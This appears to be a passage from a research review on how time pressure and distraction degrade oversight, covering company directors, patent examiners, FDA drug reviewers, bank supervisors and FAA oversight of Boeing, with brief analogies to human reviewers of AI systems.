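Directors can also become overloaded without joining another board. A board's audit, pay and nominating committees do much of its monitoring. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, compared boards where most independent directors served on at least two of these committees with boards where fewer did. The share of independent directors on more than one committee rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

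An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), gives detailed results for S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006. Boards with heavy committee duties monitored better. When share returns fell by one standard deviation, the chance that the chief executive would leave rose by 3.3 percentage points at companies with these boards and by 1.2 points at other companies. Chief executives at companies with these boards also received less pay beyond what company size and performance would predict, and managers there made less use of accounting judgements to adjust reported profits.

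The same companies did worse on matters that call for advice. When they bought other companies, their shares returned 1.5 percentage points less over the three days around the announcement. Their market value was about 5.4% lower on average, and the difference was largest at complex companies, which probably need the most advice. Faleye and colleagues later reported that these companies also spent less on research and obtained lower-quality patents.

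Faleye and colleagues suggest that a director may work longer hours to take a seat on another board because it brings new pay and prestige. Another committee on the same board brings much less of either, so she keeps her hours for that company about the same and takes the time from advising. Directors may also protect their monitoring time because they fear lawsuits. If this is right, giving directors more monitoring work can improve monitoring, provided they have something else to drop. The harm from the extra monitoring work nearly vanished at companies that kept at least one independent director off all three committees.

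A struggling company might both give its directors more committee work and have a low market value. Faleye and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the committee structure from the start of the period to predict value in later years, and the result held. In their data, boards that were busy by Fich and Shivdasani's definition also showed no significant difference in how far managers adjusted reported profits, which counts against the claim that outside seats do harm.

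### How directors and companies choose each other

In the data of Ferris and colleagues, companies with at least one director who held three or more seats had an average market-to-book ratio of 2.43, against 1.87 for the rest, and about six times the assets. The 30% higher ratio does not show that busy directors raised the value of these companies, because directors of large and successful companies receive more offers of board seats. Ferris and colleagues confirmed that directors whose companies had been more profitable held more seats and were more likely to gain another.

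This kind of selection can hide any harm from extra board seats, so finding no harm in a study like that of Ferris and colleagues is weak evidence that the extra seats are harmless.

Selection could also make busy boards look more harmful than they are, if troubled companies look for well-connected directors to rescue them. Fich and Shivdasani examined 2,314 appointments and found that companies with poor share returns were no more likely to appoint busy directors. But busy directors were more likely than others to leave after poor performance, which would leave fewer of them at the worst-performing companies and make the harm look smaller.

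A more serious problem is that a powerful chief executive may prefer directors who will not cause trouble. Ferris and colleagues cite research by Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack, who found that companies were more likely to choose directors with several board seats when the chief executive took part in the selection. Such directors might keep a failing chief executive out of loyalty, however much time they had. In Fich and Shivdasani's data, companies with busy boards were also much more likely to have a chief executive who sat on the board of a director's own company. Fich and Shivdasani allowed for these ties when they compared company value but not when they compared dismissals. The dismissal results are the strongest evidence that busy boards monitor badly, but they could be partly due to a lack of motivation instead of a lack of time.

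Adding statistical controls cannot fully solve this, because researchers don't observe loyalty or ability directly. To separate the effects of these traits from the effect of limited time, researchers need a change in a director's workload that neither she nor the company chose.

### Limits on board seats

Investors' organisations began to recommend limits on board seats before most of this research appeared. Ferris and colleagues report that in 1998 the Council of Institutional Investors advised directors with full-time jobs to serve on no more than two other boards. The National Association of Corporate Directors suggested three or four, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, opposed limits. In a 1998 survey by the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry, 56% of outside directors said they had turned down a seat, mostly for lack of time.

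In 2017 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises shareholders on how to vote, lowered its limit from six board seats per director to five, according to Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao. Most S&P 500 companies had adopted their own limits by then. The average number of seats per director at US companies fell from five to three between 1999 and 2012. Limits and directors' own reluctance to hold many seats may both have contributed to this fall, but it does not show that monitoring improved.

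A limit of five seats would affect few of the directors whom researchers call busy. Of the 1,312 directors with three or more seats in the 1995 data of Ferris and colleagues, only 79 (6%) had more than five. If every director on a board held four seats, the board would comply with the limit and still be as busy as possible by Fich and Shivdasani's definition.

A much lower limit on each director's seats could deprive young companies of useful advisers. Fich and Shivdasani declined to recommend a limit on individuals for two other reasons. Directors might have less to gain from a reputation for good monitoring, and companies may benefit when their own executives serve on other boards. They still thought some companies should rely less on directors with many seats. Their results fit better with a rule for the whole board, such as requiring most outside directors to hold fewer than three seats.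 That would let a company keep one or two well-connected directors while making sure others had time to monitor.

Any rule based on board seats also misses most of what takes up a director's time. Fich and Shivdasani counted only seats at listed companies, leaving out seats at private companies and charities as well as the director's main job. By their definition, a retired executive with three seats is busy, but a professor who runs a university department and sits on one company's board is not.

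## Natural experiments on distracted directors

When a company director dies suddenly, her surviving colleagues have more to do, but their ability and their loyalty to any chief executive stay the same. Researchers treat such events as natural experiments because they add to some directors' workloads and not to others', for reasons unrelated to how well those directors do their jobs.

The design has three steps:

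1. Find a director who sits on the boards of companies A and B, and an event at A that takes up her time.
2. Measure what changes at B, where nothing has happened.
3. Subtract the change over the same period at similar companies whose directors faced no such event. This removes anything that affected all companies at once, such as a fall in the stock market.

The multitask model predicts that B will get fewer of her hours.

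### When a fellow director dies

In *Distracted Directors* (2014), Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel identified 633 deaths of independent directors at US companies between 1988 and 2007. They looked at the other companies where the surviving independent directors served, which gave them 2,551 cases. If an independent director of Apple had died, for example, the sample would include every other company with one of Apple's surviving independent directors on its board.

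When a director dies, their committee duties pass mainly to the other members of the same committee, so some surviving directors take on more extra work than others. Falato and colleagues therefore separate the 843 cases in which the shared director had served on a committee with the person who died from those in which she had only sat on the same board.

After sudden deaths, share prices fell by an average of 1.55% at companies with a director who had shared a committee with the deceased. At the other companies, they rose by 0.19%, which could easily be due to chance. The gap of 1.74 percentage points is the estimated effect of the extra committee work.

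Ljungqvist and Raff object that a death also leaves the board one member short until the company appoints a replacement. But directors in both groups had lost a colleague from the same board, so a smaller board is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Committee colleagues may have known the dead director better and grieved more, though grief would also distract them from their other companies.

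The 2,551 cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because many come from the same event. Sudden deaths account for 1,084 of the cases, but *Director attention and firm value* (Renjie and Verwijmeren) reports only 220 sudden deaths, so each death appears about five times on average, through different companies.

The differences in how far share prices fell are consistent with directors being short of time. Prices fell more where the shared committee was the audit committee, which probably takes the most time, and where directors already held many seats. Sanders (2015), in a summary also called *Distracted Directors*, adds that they fell more at companies with small boards and frequent meetings.

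Share prices only show what investors expect, so Falato and colleagues also followed what the companies did afterwards. The quality of the companies' reported earnings declined, and their chief executives extracted more pay. The loss in share value tended to last. The deaths of 189 chief executives, which probably disrupt a board more than the death of a director, led to somewhat larger falls in share price at linked companies.

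### When a merger removes a board seat

When one company buys another, most directors of the acquired company lose their seats there, which can give them more time for their other boards. *Busy directors and firm performance* (Hauser, 2018) studied companies that had no part in the merger but where these directors still served. For each seat a director lost, return on assets at her remaining companies rose by about 0.3 percentage points compared with others in the same industry. At the median company in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and some smaller US companies, that is nearly $6 million a year in operating income.

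A merger might improve a director's work for reasons other than the time she gains by losing a board seat. She may learn from the negotiations, or the takeover may frighten her into working harder. Hauser tested this with bids that the buyer later withdrew. Directors in those cases went through the negotiations and the threat of a takeover but kept their seats, and their other companies showed no similar improvement.

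His second test compared lost seats by distance. A seat on a faraway board takes more time because of the travel, so losing it should free more hours. The gains were largest when the lost seat was far away, which neither experience nor fear would explain. Directors who lost a seat also became about 4% more likely to join a committee on each of their remaining boards, and about 3% more likely to chair one.

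In *Busy directors and firm performance*, Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021) repeated the study with a longer sample and confirmed the gains in profitability and company value. The gains were greater when the acquired company and the director's remaining company were in different industries. A director who loses a seat in the same industry gains time but may also lose a source of knowledge useful to her remaining company.

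A director who loses a board seat gains time but also loses contacts. Anna Bergman Brown, Jing Dai and Emanuel Zur tried to separate the two effects in a study for *The Accounting Review*, which they summarise in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* They also used mergers, but ranked the acquired companies by how well connected their boards were. Companies whose directors had lost a seat on a poorly connected board improved most. Where the lost board was very well connected, performance stayed the same or got worse, so the lost contacts cancelled out the benefit of the extra time.

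Brown and colleagues judged monitoring by the quality of a company's financial reports. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Zur works, they judged advising by spending on research and development, the return on that spending, and how far investment departed from its expected level. Both monitoring and advising improved on average when directors became less busy. Losing good contacts reduced or reversed the gain in advising but had no significant effect on monitoring, which depended most on workload. An AI overseer's work is mostly monitoring, so the monitoring result is the most relevant of the merger findings.

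Brown and colleagues also found a smaller improvement when the director who lost a seat was a chief executive or finance chief elsewhere. They suggest that such people spend the extra time on their main job. Similarly, an overseer whose other duties are reduced may not spend the extra time on oversight.

### Illness, awards and trouble at work

Deaths and mergers are rare, so Masulis and Zhang (2017), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, examined how often ordinary life distracts directors and how much this harms their companies. They tracked independent directors of S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013 and recorded serious illnesses, injuries and major awards, as well as events at the directors' other companies, including mergers, a change of chief executive, misconduct investigations, financial distress and falling performance. An event at another company counted only if the director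 had an important role there or the company was one of the larger ones she served. A director counted as distracted if such events covered at least half of the company's financial year, or at least a quarter for illness or injury.

By this definition, 21.9% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year. The same director was 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of a company's board meetings in a year when she was distracted, a large increase relative to the 2.4% of directors who miss that many in an average year. Distracted directors were also more likely to leave the board unexpectedly. Those who traded in the company's shares made 0.82 fewer trades a year, compared with a median of two. Masulis and Zhang interpret the drop in trading as a sign that these directors knew less about the company.

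Company value fell too. Masulis and Zhang measured it with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. Replacement cost is hard to observe, so researchers usually substitute the accounting value, which makes Tobin's Q nearly the same as the market-to-book ratio. On a board of nine, one distracted independent director lowered return on assets by about 0.45 percentage points and Tobin's Q by about 2%. (The paper gives 3.8%, but that compares the change in the logarithm of Tobin's Q with the logarithm itself. A fall of 0.02 in the logarithm is a fall of about 2% in Tobin's Q.)

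Many directors have a demanding job as well as a board seat. Stein and Zhao (*Independent executive directors*, 2019) studied directors who were executives of other listed companies, and counted them as distracted when their employer's share return was in the bottom fifth. For an average director, the chance of missing more than a quarter of the board's meetings was 2.04% when distracted and 1.56% otherwise. Having one distracted executive on a board was associated with a return on assets 0.35 percentage points lower and a Tobin's Q 2.2% lower. A member of an AI safety committee who runs a company or a university department could be distracted in the same way, even with no other board seat.

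Renjie and Verwijmeren used whole industries instead of single companies. They looked for quarters when share prices in an industry became unusually volatile, and gave each outside director a distraction score for every company she served:

score = Σ min(1, value of other company ÷ value of this company) × (1 if the other company's industry is in turmoil, otherwise 0).

The sum covers her seats in industries other than this company's. Suppose a director of a $2 billion retailer also sits on the board of a $1 billion carmaker when the car industry is in turmoil. Her score at the retailer is 0.5, because directors tend to give less attention to their smaller companies. If she is one of the retailer's five outside directors and the other four are not distracted, the board's score is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1. The average score among boards with any distraction was 0.21.

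At that average level of distraction, Tobin's Q was 2.3% to 3.3% lower than with none, and the company's shares returned about 0.7 percentage points less in the quarter. Managers invested slightly less and were no more likely to buy other companies. They did not catch up once the directors' attention returned, so Renjie and Verwijmeren conclude that managers mostly put in less effort while nobody was pressing them.

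The three teams disagree about acquisitions. Masulis and Zhang found that companies with distracted directors made deals that investors liked less, especially if those directors had acquisition experience. Stein and Zhao found the same, but Renjie and Verwijmeren found no loss of quality in the deals that went ahead. The effect of distraction on strategic decisions is therefore less certain than its effect on attendance, which all three teams found.

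### Did monitoring get worse, or only company value?

A fall in profits could mean that distracted directors gave less advice, which would matter little for AI oversight. Dismissals of failing chief executives are a better test of monitoring. In the earlier comparison of busy and less busy boards, directors may have tolerated failure out of loyalty, but trouble at a director's own employer takes up her time without making her more loyal to the chief executive she oversees.

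Stein and Zhao studied 571 dismissals, about ten times as many as Fich and Shivdasani. When a company's performance fell from the upper quartile to the lower, the chance of dismissal rose by 95% if no director was distracted and by 73% if one was. This difference is much smaller than the one between busy and less busy boards, perhaps because only one director was affected, or because loyalty accounted for part of the earlier result.

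Chief executives were also paid 2.0% more when a distracted executive sat on the board, and the increase was greater when that director was on the committee that sets their pay. Companies with distracted directors adjusted their reported profits more and had to correct their accounts more often because of irregularities. At least one distracted director sat on the board in 31% of the cases where a company made such a correction, compared with 19% of all company-years. Stein and Zhao still found a significant link after adjusting for other differences between the companies.

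Masulis and Zhang judged accounting quality by how far a company's audit fee exceeded what its size, complexity and risk would predict. An unexpectedly high fee suggests that the auditors found something that needed extra work. Fees rose when directors on the audit committee were distracted, but much less when the distracted directors were not on that committee. This pattern is expected if distraction weakens monitoring, because the audit committee is responsible for the accounts. The link was weaker when Masulis and Zhang compared each company only with itself in other years.

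The change in accounting quality was also small. If a third of a company's independent directors became distracted, the predicted probability of fraud would rise from 41.99% to 42.29%. Both figures are so high because they come from a matched sample rather than from companies in general. Masulis and Zhang call the effect large because unexplained fees rose by twice their median. But unexplained fees are the difference between actual and predicted fees, so their median is close to zero and almost any change would be large relative to it.

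Masulis and Zhang also examined outside directors with business ties to the company, who can give advice but are not credible monitors. When these directors were distracted, there was no detectable effect on the company. They take this as evidence that the harm comes mainly from lost monitoring. But boards have far fewer of these directors, so a modest effect would be hard to find.

### How large the effects are

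The table gives the main estimates. The first column is the rise in the share of affected directors who missed more than about a quarter of their meetings.

| What happened | Poor attendance (percentage points) | Return on assets (percentage points) | Company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee colleague died suddenly at another company | – | – | −1.55% |
| A merger removed one board seat | – | +0.3 | about +2% |
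| Illness, an award or events elsewhere distracted one director in nine | +1.2 | −0.45 | −2% |
| One director's employer was in trouble | +0.5 | −0.35 | −2.2% |
| Another company's industry was in turmoil | +0.2 | – | −2.3% to −3.3% |
| Another company lost analyst coverage | +0.4 | – | −0.03% |

The last row comes from Ljungqvist and Raff, whose results are the main evidence against a general harm from distraction. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 US brokers closed their research departments, and their analysts stopped reporting on thousands of companies. Directors of those companies responded by attending more meetings there. Their attendance at their other companies fell slightly on average, but the effect on the share prices of these other companies was indistinguishable from zero.

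The average combines two opposite responses. Directors became 0.65 points more likely to meet the attendance standard at the second company when one company's earnings helped to predict the other's, and 0.86 points less likely when the earnings were unrelated. Share prices moved in the same directions, but the effect was clear only when at least two of a company's directors were affected. In those cases, prices fell by 0.38% at unrelated companies and rose by 0.14% at related ones. These results support the idea of monitoring synergies.

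Losing an analyst is a mild distraction compared with a death or a crisis, so a small average effect is consistent with the other results. Masulis and Zhang also found that longer distractions and multiple simultaneous ones did more damage.

The estimates for company value are harder to believe than those for profit. If a distraction costs a company 3% of one year's profit, and the company is worth 15 times its annual profit, its value should fall by 0.2%. The estimated drops are around ten times as large. Investors may expect lasting harm, as they apparently did after the deaths, but Masulis and Zhang found that distractions mainly affected the current year. The evidence that distraction is harmful is much stronger than the evidence that one distracted director lowers a company's value by 2%.

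Attendance changed so little that most distracted directors must have kept going to enough meetings to avoid being named in the company's annual filing. That fits the multitask model, but it also means that the studies rarely have direct evidence for the assumption that distracted directors prepared less. The drop in share trading is only indirect evidence.

### Could the event harm the company in another way?

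The design fails if an event at A affects B by some route other than the director's time. For example, a weak director could contribute to a crisis at A and also do a bad job at B. Masulis and Zhang's study is open to this problem because its most common distraction was falling share performance at another company. They repeated the analysis using only illness, awards and events unrelated to poor performance, and the results were consistent with the main ones. With illness and awards alone, the estimated harm to profits and value was similar in size but less certain, because such events are rare.

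Renjie and Verwijmeren chose industry turmoil to avoid this problem, since one director can hardly upset a whole industry. But the turmoil may also affect the company directly. If a retailer appointed a carmaker's director because it depends on the car industry, a slump in car sales would hurt the retailer even if the director weren't distracted. A boom should then help the retailer, but Renjie and Verwijmeren found that company value fell after good shocks as well as bad ones. Leaving out suppliers, customers and the oil and gas industry made little difference.

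Distracting events are not spread evenly among directors either. In Masulis and Zhang's data, distracted directors held about one more seat than average, because someone with more seats has more chances of a crisis at one of them. Simply comparing companies with and without distracted directors would therefore bring back the selection problem that the design is meant to remove. Masulis and Zhang dealt with this by comparing each company with itself in other years. Stein and Zhao's broadest comparison adjusted only for industry, year and observed features of the company, but they got similar results when they matched companies with a newly distracted director to others that had performed equally well the year before.

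No single study rules out every explanation other than directors' limited time. A hidden link between industries cannot explain what happened after a director died, and a director's weakness cannot explain why losing a distant seat helped more than losing a nearby one. An alternative explanation would have to differ from one study to the next.

When a director is distracted, colleagues usually make less effort too. A larger board may still limit the harm, but it is not a dependable safeguard. Stein and Zhao found more harm on small boards, and Renjie and Verwijmeren found that one distracted director did less harm when the board had more outside directors. However, Masulis and Zhang found clearer effects on boards of eleven or more than on boards of seven or fewer.

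### Investors who stop watching the board

Shareholders oversee directors, and the largest shareholders are usually institutions such as mutual funds, pension funds and insurers. *Monitoring the Monitor* (Liu, Low and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens to a board when these investors are distracted. If a fund owns shares in a bank and a drug company, for instance, and drug shares rise or fall sharply, the fund's managers have a reason to study the drug industry and give the bank less thought. The paper counts a sector as distracting in any quarter when it had the highest or lowest return of the twelve sectors.

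One study examined 1.8 million votes that mutual funds cast in director elections, only 6% of which opposed the candidate. It compared different funds voting on the same candidate, which ruled out differences between candidates as an explanation. A fund that was one standard deviation more distracted was about 4% less likely to oppose an independent director, and 7.5% less likely to oppose one who held three or more board seats or had social ties to the chief executive. Distracted funds also relied more on voting advisers' recommendations.

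Directors did less when their company's investors were distracted. For each standard deviation increase in distraction, the chance that a director missed at least a quarter of the meetings rose by almost 17%. Since only about 1% of directors miss that many, this is fewer than two extra directors in a thousand. Boards also met 2.6% less often, which for an average board means one fewer meeting every five years. Companies paid their chief executives more than expected and adjusted their reported profits more, but only if the board or its main committees included directors who held many board seats or had social ties to the chief executive.

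The investors in this study were short of attention, but nothing made the directors busier. The directors lost some of their motivation because nobody was checking on them. Missed meetings therefore don't prove that an overseer lacks time. Staff who review safety incidents at an AI developer could lose motivation in the same way if the board were too busy to question them. Giving those staff more hours would do little if they no longer expected anyone to read their work.

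### Overseers who never had enough time

Most of these studies measure what happens when directors have less time than usual, but many AI overseers may have too little time every day. Comparing such an overseer's work across months would show no decline, because the work would be poor throughout.

A chronic shortage of time can make an extra distraction look harmless. Suppose a reviewer recognises nine in ten of the dangerous items she reads. If she has time to read all 100 items in her queue, a distraction that takes half her time cuts her catch rate from 90% to 45%. If she only has time for 20, the same distraction cuts it from 18% to 9%. The drop is much smaller in the second case because she was already missing most of the dangerous items.

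Masulis and Zhang found that distracting directors with fewer than three seats did more damage than distracting busier ones, perhaps because busy directors have fewer hours to lose. Falato and colleagues instead found larger losses where directors were already busy and may have found it harder to absorb extra work. The evidence does not show which effect usually dominates.

Hauser provides better evidence about a lasting shortage, because he studied directors who gained time by losing a board seat. They improved even though their skills and authority had not changed, as the claim about attention requires. If their normal workload had left them enough time for every board, losing a seat would have made no difference. Hauser concludes that they were working under "a binding time constraint".

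More time seems to improve directors' oversight only if they are willing to use it to challenge the chief executive. Masulis and Zhang found that distraction did more harm when the director had joined the board before the current chief executive took over, and so was less likely to owe the seat to that person. Stein and Zhao found a similar pattern, and Falato and colleagues found larger losses at companies with stronger governance. A company loses less from a director's distraction if she would not have challenged the chief executive anyway. Giving more time to reviewers who depend on the people they check may therefore do little to improve an AI developer's oversight.

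Researchers disagree about what companies should do with these results. Falato and colleagues, like Renjie and Verwijmeren, think the results support limits on board seats. Hauser warns that his results do not justify intervening in companies' hiring decisions. He did not weigh the drawbacks of an extra seat against the experience and contacts it brings, and he compared the same directors with more and less work, whereas a limit would change who serves. An AI company that barred busy people from its safety committee might replace an expert who has too little time with someone who has plenty of time but understands less. Hauser's evidence more directly supports keeping the expert and reducing her other work.

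## Inspectors and examiners who work to fixed time budgets

The studies of directors record what took up their time, such as a merger or an illness, but not how many hours they spent on each company. Public agencies often have rules that set how many hours an examiner gets for each case. Examiners take one case after another, much as staff at an AI developer work through flagged incidents, and some of their mistakes are discovered later, when a court strikes down a patent or a regulator withdraws a drug. They also do little advising, so if their work gets worse when their hours fall, the decline is in their checking.

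### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

To get a US patent, an inventor needs an invention that is new and would not have been obvious to a specialist. An examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications, and either grants the patent or explains in writing why not. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a good reason to refuse it has to grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application.

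The US Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours an examiner gets for each application according to technical field and pay grade, and enforces them with a quota that it checks every two weeks. Each promotion reduces those hours. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman compared the decisions of about 9,000 examiners before and after promotion, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so promotion should not bring easier cases.

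The table shows the hours for inventions in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields. The last column separates the effect of promotion from that of years in the job.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 (percentage points) | Rise after allowing for years of experience (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
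| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with power to sign some decisions | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The hours allotted to a patent examiner per application fall by almost half from grade 7 to grade 14. An examiner who spends 80 hours every two weeks on AI applications has to finish 1.8 of them at grade 7 and 3.4 at grade 14. The grant rate, which averaged 68%, rises by 10 to 19 percentage points between those grades.

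Promoted examiners searched less. Frakes and Wasserman measured searching by the share of earlier documents cited in a granted patent that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had supplied. This share averaged 55%. Promoted examiners also made fewer objections that an invention was obvious. These objections take especially long to prepare because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, whereas one document is enough to show that an invention is not new. The multitask model predicts this pattern because the quota counts only finished applications.

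The additional grants could still have been correct if senior examiners are better at recognising a good invention. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices allowed 44% of the US patents in this group, and the share fell after promotions that cut an examiner's time. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, later challenges in the United States also point to more mistakes among the extra patents, while applicants turned down by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal. Most of the errors therefore seem to be patents that should have been refused.

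Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, but the other changes explain the results less well. Grant rates jumped when examiners reached grade 14 and then fell, by more than five points among those who stayed into a ninth year. If examiners were simply becoming lax with age, the rates would rise gradually every year. Pay also rises within a grade, with no matching rise in grants. The last two promotions weaken supervision by letting examiners sign off their own decisions, but 14.8 points of the 18.6-point rise in grant rates came before them.

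Incentives are harder to set aside, because the quota makes the shorter allowance matter. Without a quota, a reviewer with fewer hours might finish late instead of searching less.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This figure is the top of their range and requires some extrapolation, since no examiner in their data had twice a junior examiner's hours. According to Jotwell, they estimate that the extra examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in application and litigation costs.

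### Drug reviewers and the end of the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs until 1992. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return required it to decide nine in ten applications on time. The FDA had 12 months, later cut to 10, for a standard drug and six months for a priority drug, which is one that offers a significant improvement over existing treatments. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

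Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA's drug approvals bunched just before its review deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the result in the same journal. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the work with data covering a longer period.

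The bunching is clear. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to win approval that month as a comparable drug had been before deadlines existed. The ratio was about 2 in the fourth month, 11 in the seventh and 1.5 in the eighth. (The paper describes this as an eightfold rise in the approval rate between the fourth and sixth months, but its ratios compare each month with the same month under the old system.)

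To study safety, Carpenter and colleagues took 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the number of drugs the company already had approved, which is a rough check on whether familiar companies receive gentler treatment.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs |
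|---|---|
| New warning of a serious risk on the label | 3.27 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| A dosage form leaves the market | 1.54 (could be chance) |

Lack of time alone cannot explain these figures, because a drug approved in its fourth month had a shorter review than one approved in its sixth. The reason the review ended may matter. Reviewers could approve the earlier drug because they had finished, but may have approved the later one because the deadline was close. Records of meetings with the agency's outside advisers suggested that the work suffered in the final stage, when staff settle the label and the plan for managing risks. But simple drugs also tend to be approved quickly, and they would look safer however carefully anyone reviewed them. The adjustments only partly account for this.

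Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli went further in *Time Enough for Safety* and rejected the finding. They argued that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious confounding variables and that the data contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had been among the FDA's critics of the 2008 study. Withdrawals are rare, so a few misclassified drugs can change a result like this one, and it is also difficult to show that deadlines do no harm. The ratios in the table are best treated as unconfirmed.

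Another objection is that more time might not have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that drugs with priority status or a serious warning at approval were more likely to have safety problems later, but that other easily quantified information from the review generally did not predict these problems. They conclude that reviewers may be unable to see these dangers in the data they have. If so, reviewers are limited by information rather than time. The conclusion is weaker for dangers that a reviewer would notice only by reading closely, because such details are hard to quantify.

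### December approvals

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoid part of this dispute by studying deadlines that no law imposes. They found that December accounts for 15% of drug approvals in the United States and 21% in a group of European and Asian countries, compared with the 8% expected from an even spread. Approvals also rise at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The FDA's own reporting year ends in September, so a yearly quota would not produce a surge in December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers are trying to finish pending applications before these dates.

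Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year, though the US estimate is borderline. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because the December drugs had been on sale for less time. The gap was larger in years when more approvals fell in December. In the United States, drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also drew more reports of adverse effects.

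The popularity or difficulty of the drugs does not seem to explain the extra reports. Allowing for the size of the US market made little difference, and the December drugs were no more novel than others. Companies also did not seem to time risky applications to fall due in December. Reviewers' skill and closeness to the industry are poor explanations too, since neither is likely to change in the week before a national holiday. However, nobody observed how many hours the reviewers spent, so haste is only inferred from the timing.

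Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. To get the lower figure, they multiply 77 December approvals by 1,200 adverse reports per drug, treat 20% of the total as excess, and count the 7.6% of those reports that involve a death. But a report records a suspicion, and patients who take a drug sometimes die of something else. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

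Reviewers in a hurry could get through their work by rejecting drugs as well as by approving them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are more attractive because agencies publicise them, while nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients protest against a rejection at once, whereas the side effects of a bad approval may take years to appear.

### How bank supervisors divide their hours

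Patent examiners get a fixed amount of time for each case, but bank supervisors decide how to divide their hours among banks, which makes the effect of supervision time harder to measure. Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so the most heavily supervised banks may also be the riskiest, even if supervision makes every bank safer.

In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) built a model of how Federal Reserve supervisors choose where to spend their time and fitted it to records of their work hours. They found that supervision has a significant effect on a bank's risk and that it has large economies of scale, meaning that a bank ten times the size needs much less than ten times the hours for the same effect.

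Supervisors gave large banks more weight than this alone would justify, especially after the 2008 financial crisis. Hours moved towards the large banks, and average risk across all banks rose. The shift may still have been reasonable, because the failure of a large bank can damage the whole financial system, and an average that counts every bank equally would not show the benefit of preventing one. The hours show which banks supervisors gave priority to, but not why. The reason could have been concern for the financial system or a close relationship with the biggest banks.

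Eisenbach (2016), writing for the New York Fed's blog, reports that when a troubled bank needs more attention, supervisors take the hours from small banks and give large ones as much attention as before. The model also estimates the value of an additional hour of supervision, which was highest around the financial crisis. Simulations in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* indicate that limits on supervisors' time have large effects on how banks fare. These results assume that the model fairly describes how supervisors decide, which is a stronger assumption than the patent study requires.

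### The office that oversaw Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, partly because of a flaw in the flight-control software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had missed the flaw when it certified the aircraft. Like many regulators, the FAA delegates much of the checking. Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and an FAA office oversees them.

*Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (Insurance Journal, 2021) reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General found the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources. The Inspector General also found that the agency had not yet set up thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs.

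Yet the Inspector General's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, gives more direct reasons for the failure. The FAA followed its established process, but its guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing aircraft. Communication was poor, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The audit also cites concerns about undue pressure within the Boeing unit that did the delegated work, a problem of incentives and closeness to industry.

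More engineers might have asked for the missing assessments, or they might have worked through the same inadequate guidance with less overtime. One accident investigation can't show which is more likely, because it offers no comparison with a similar office that had more staff. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations on certification and oversight, but the Inspector General still doubted that the agency's current structure and processes could identify future high-risk problems at the Boeing unit. The case is much weaker evidence about time than the patent study, but it shows how several shortages can occur at once.

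### What carries over to AI safety reports

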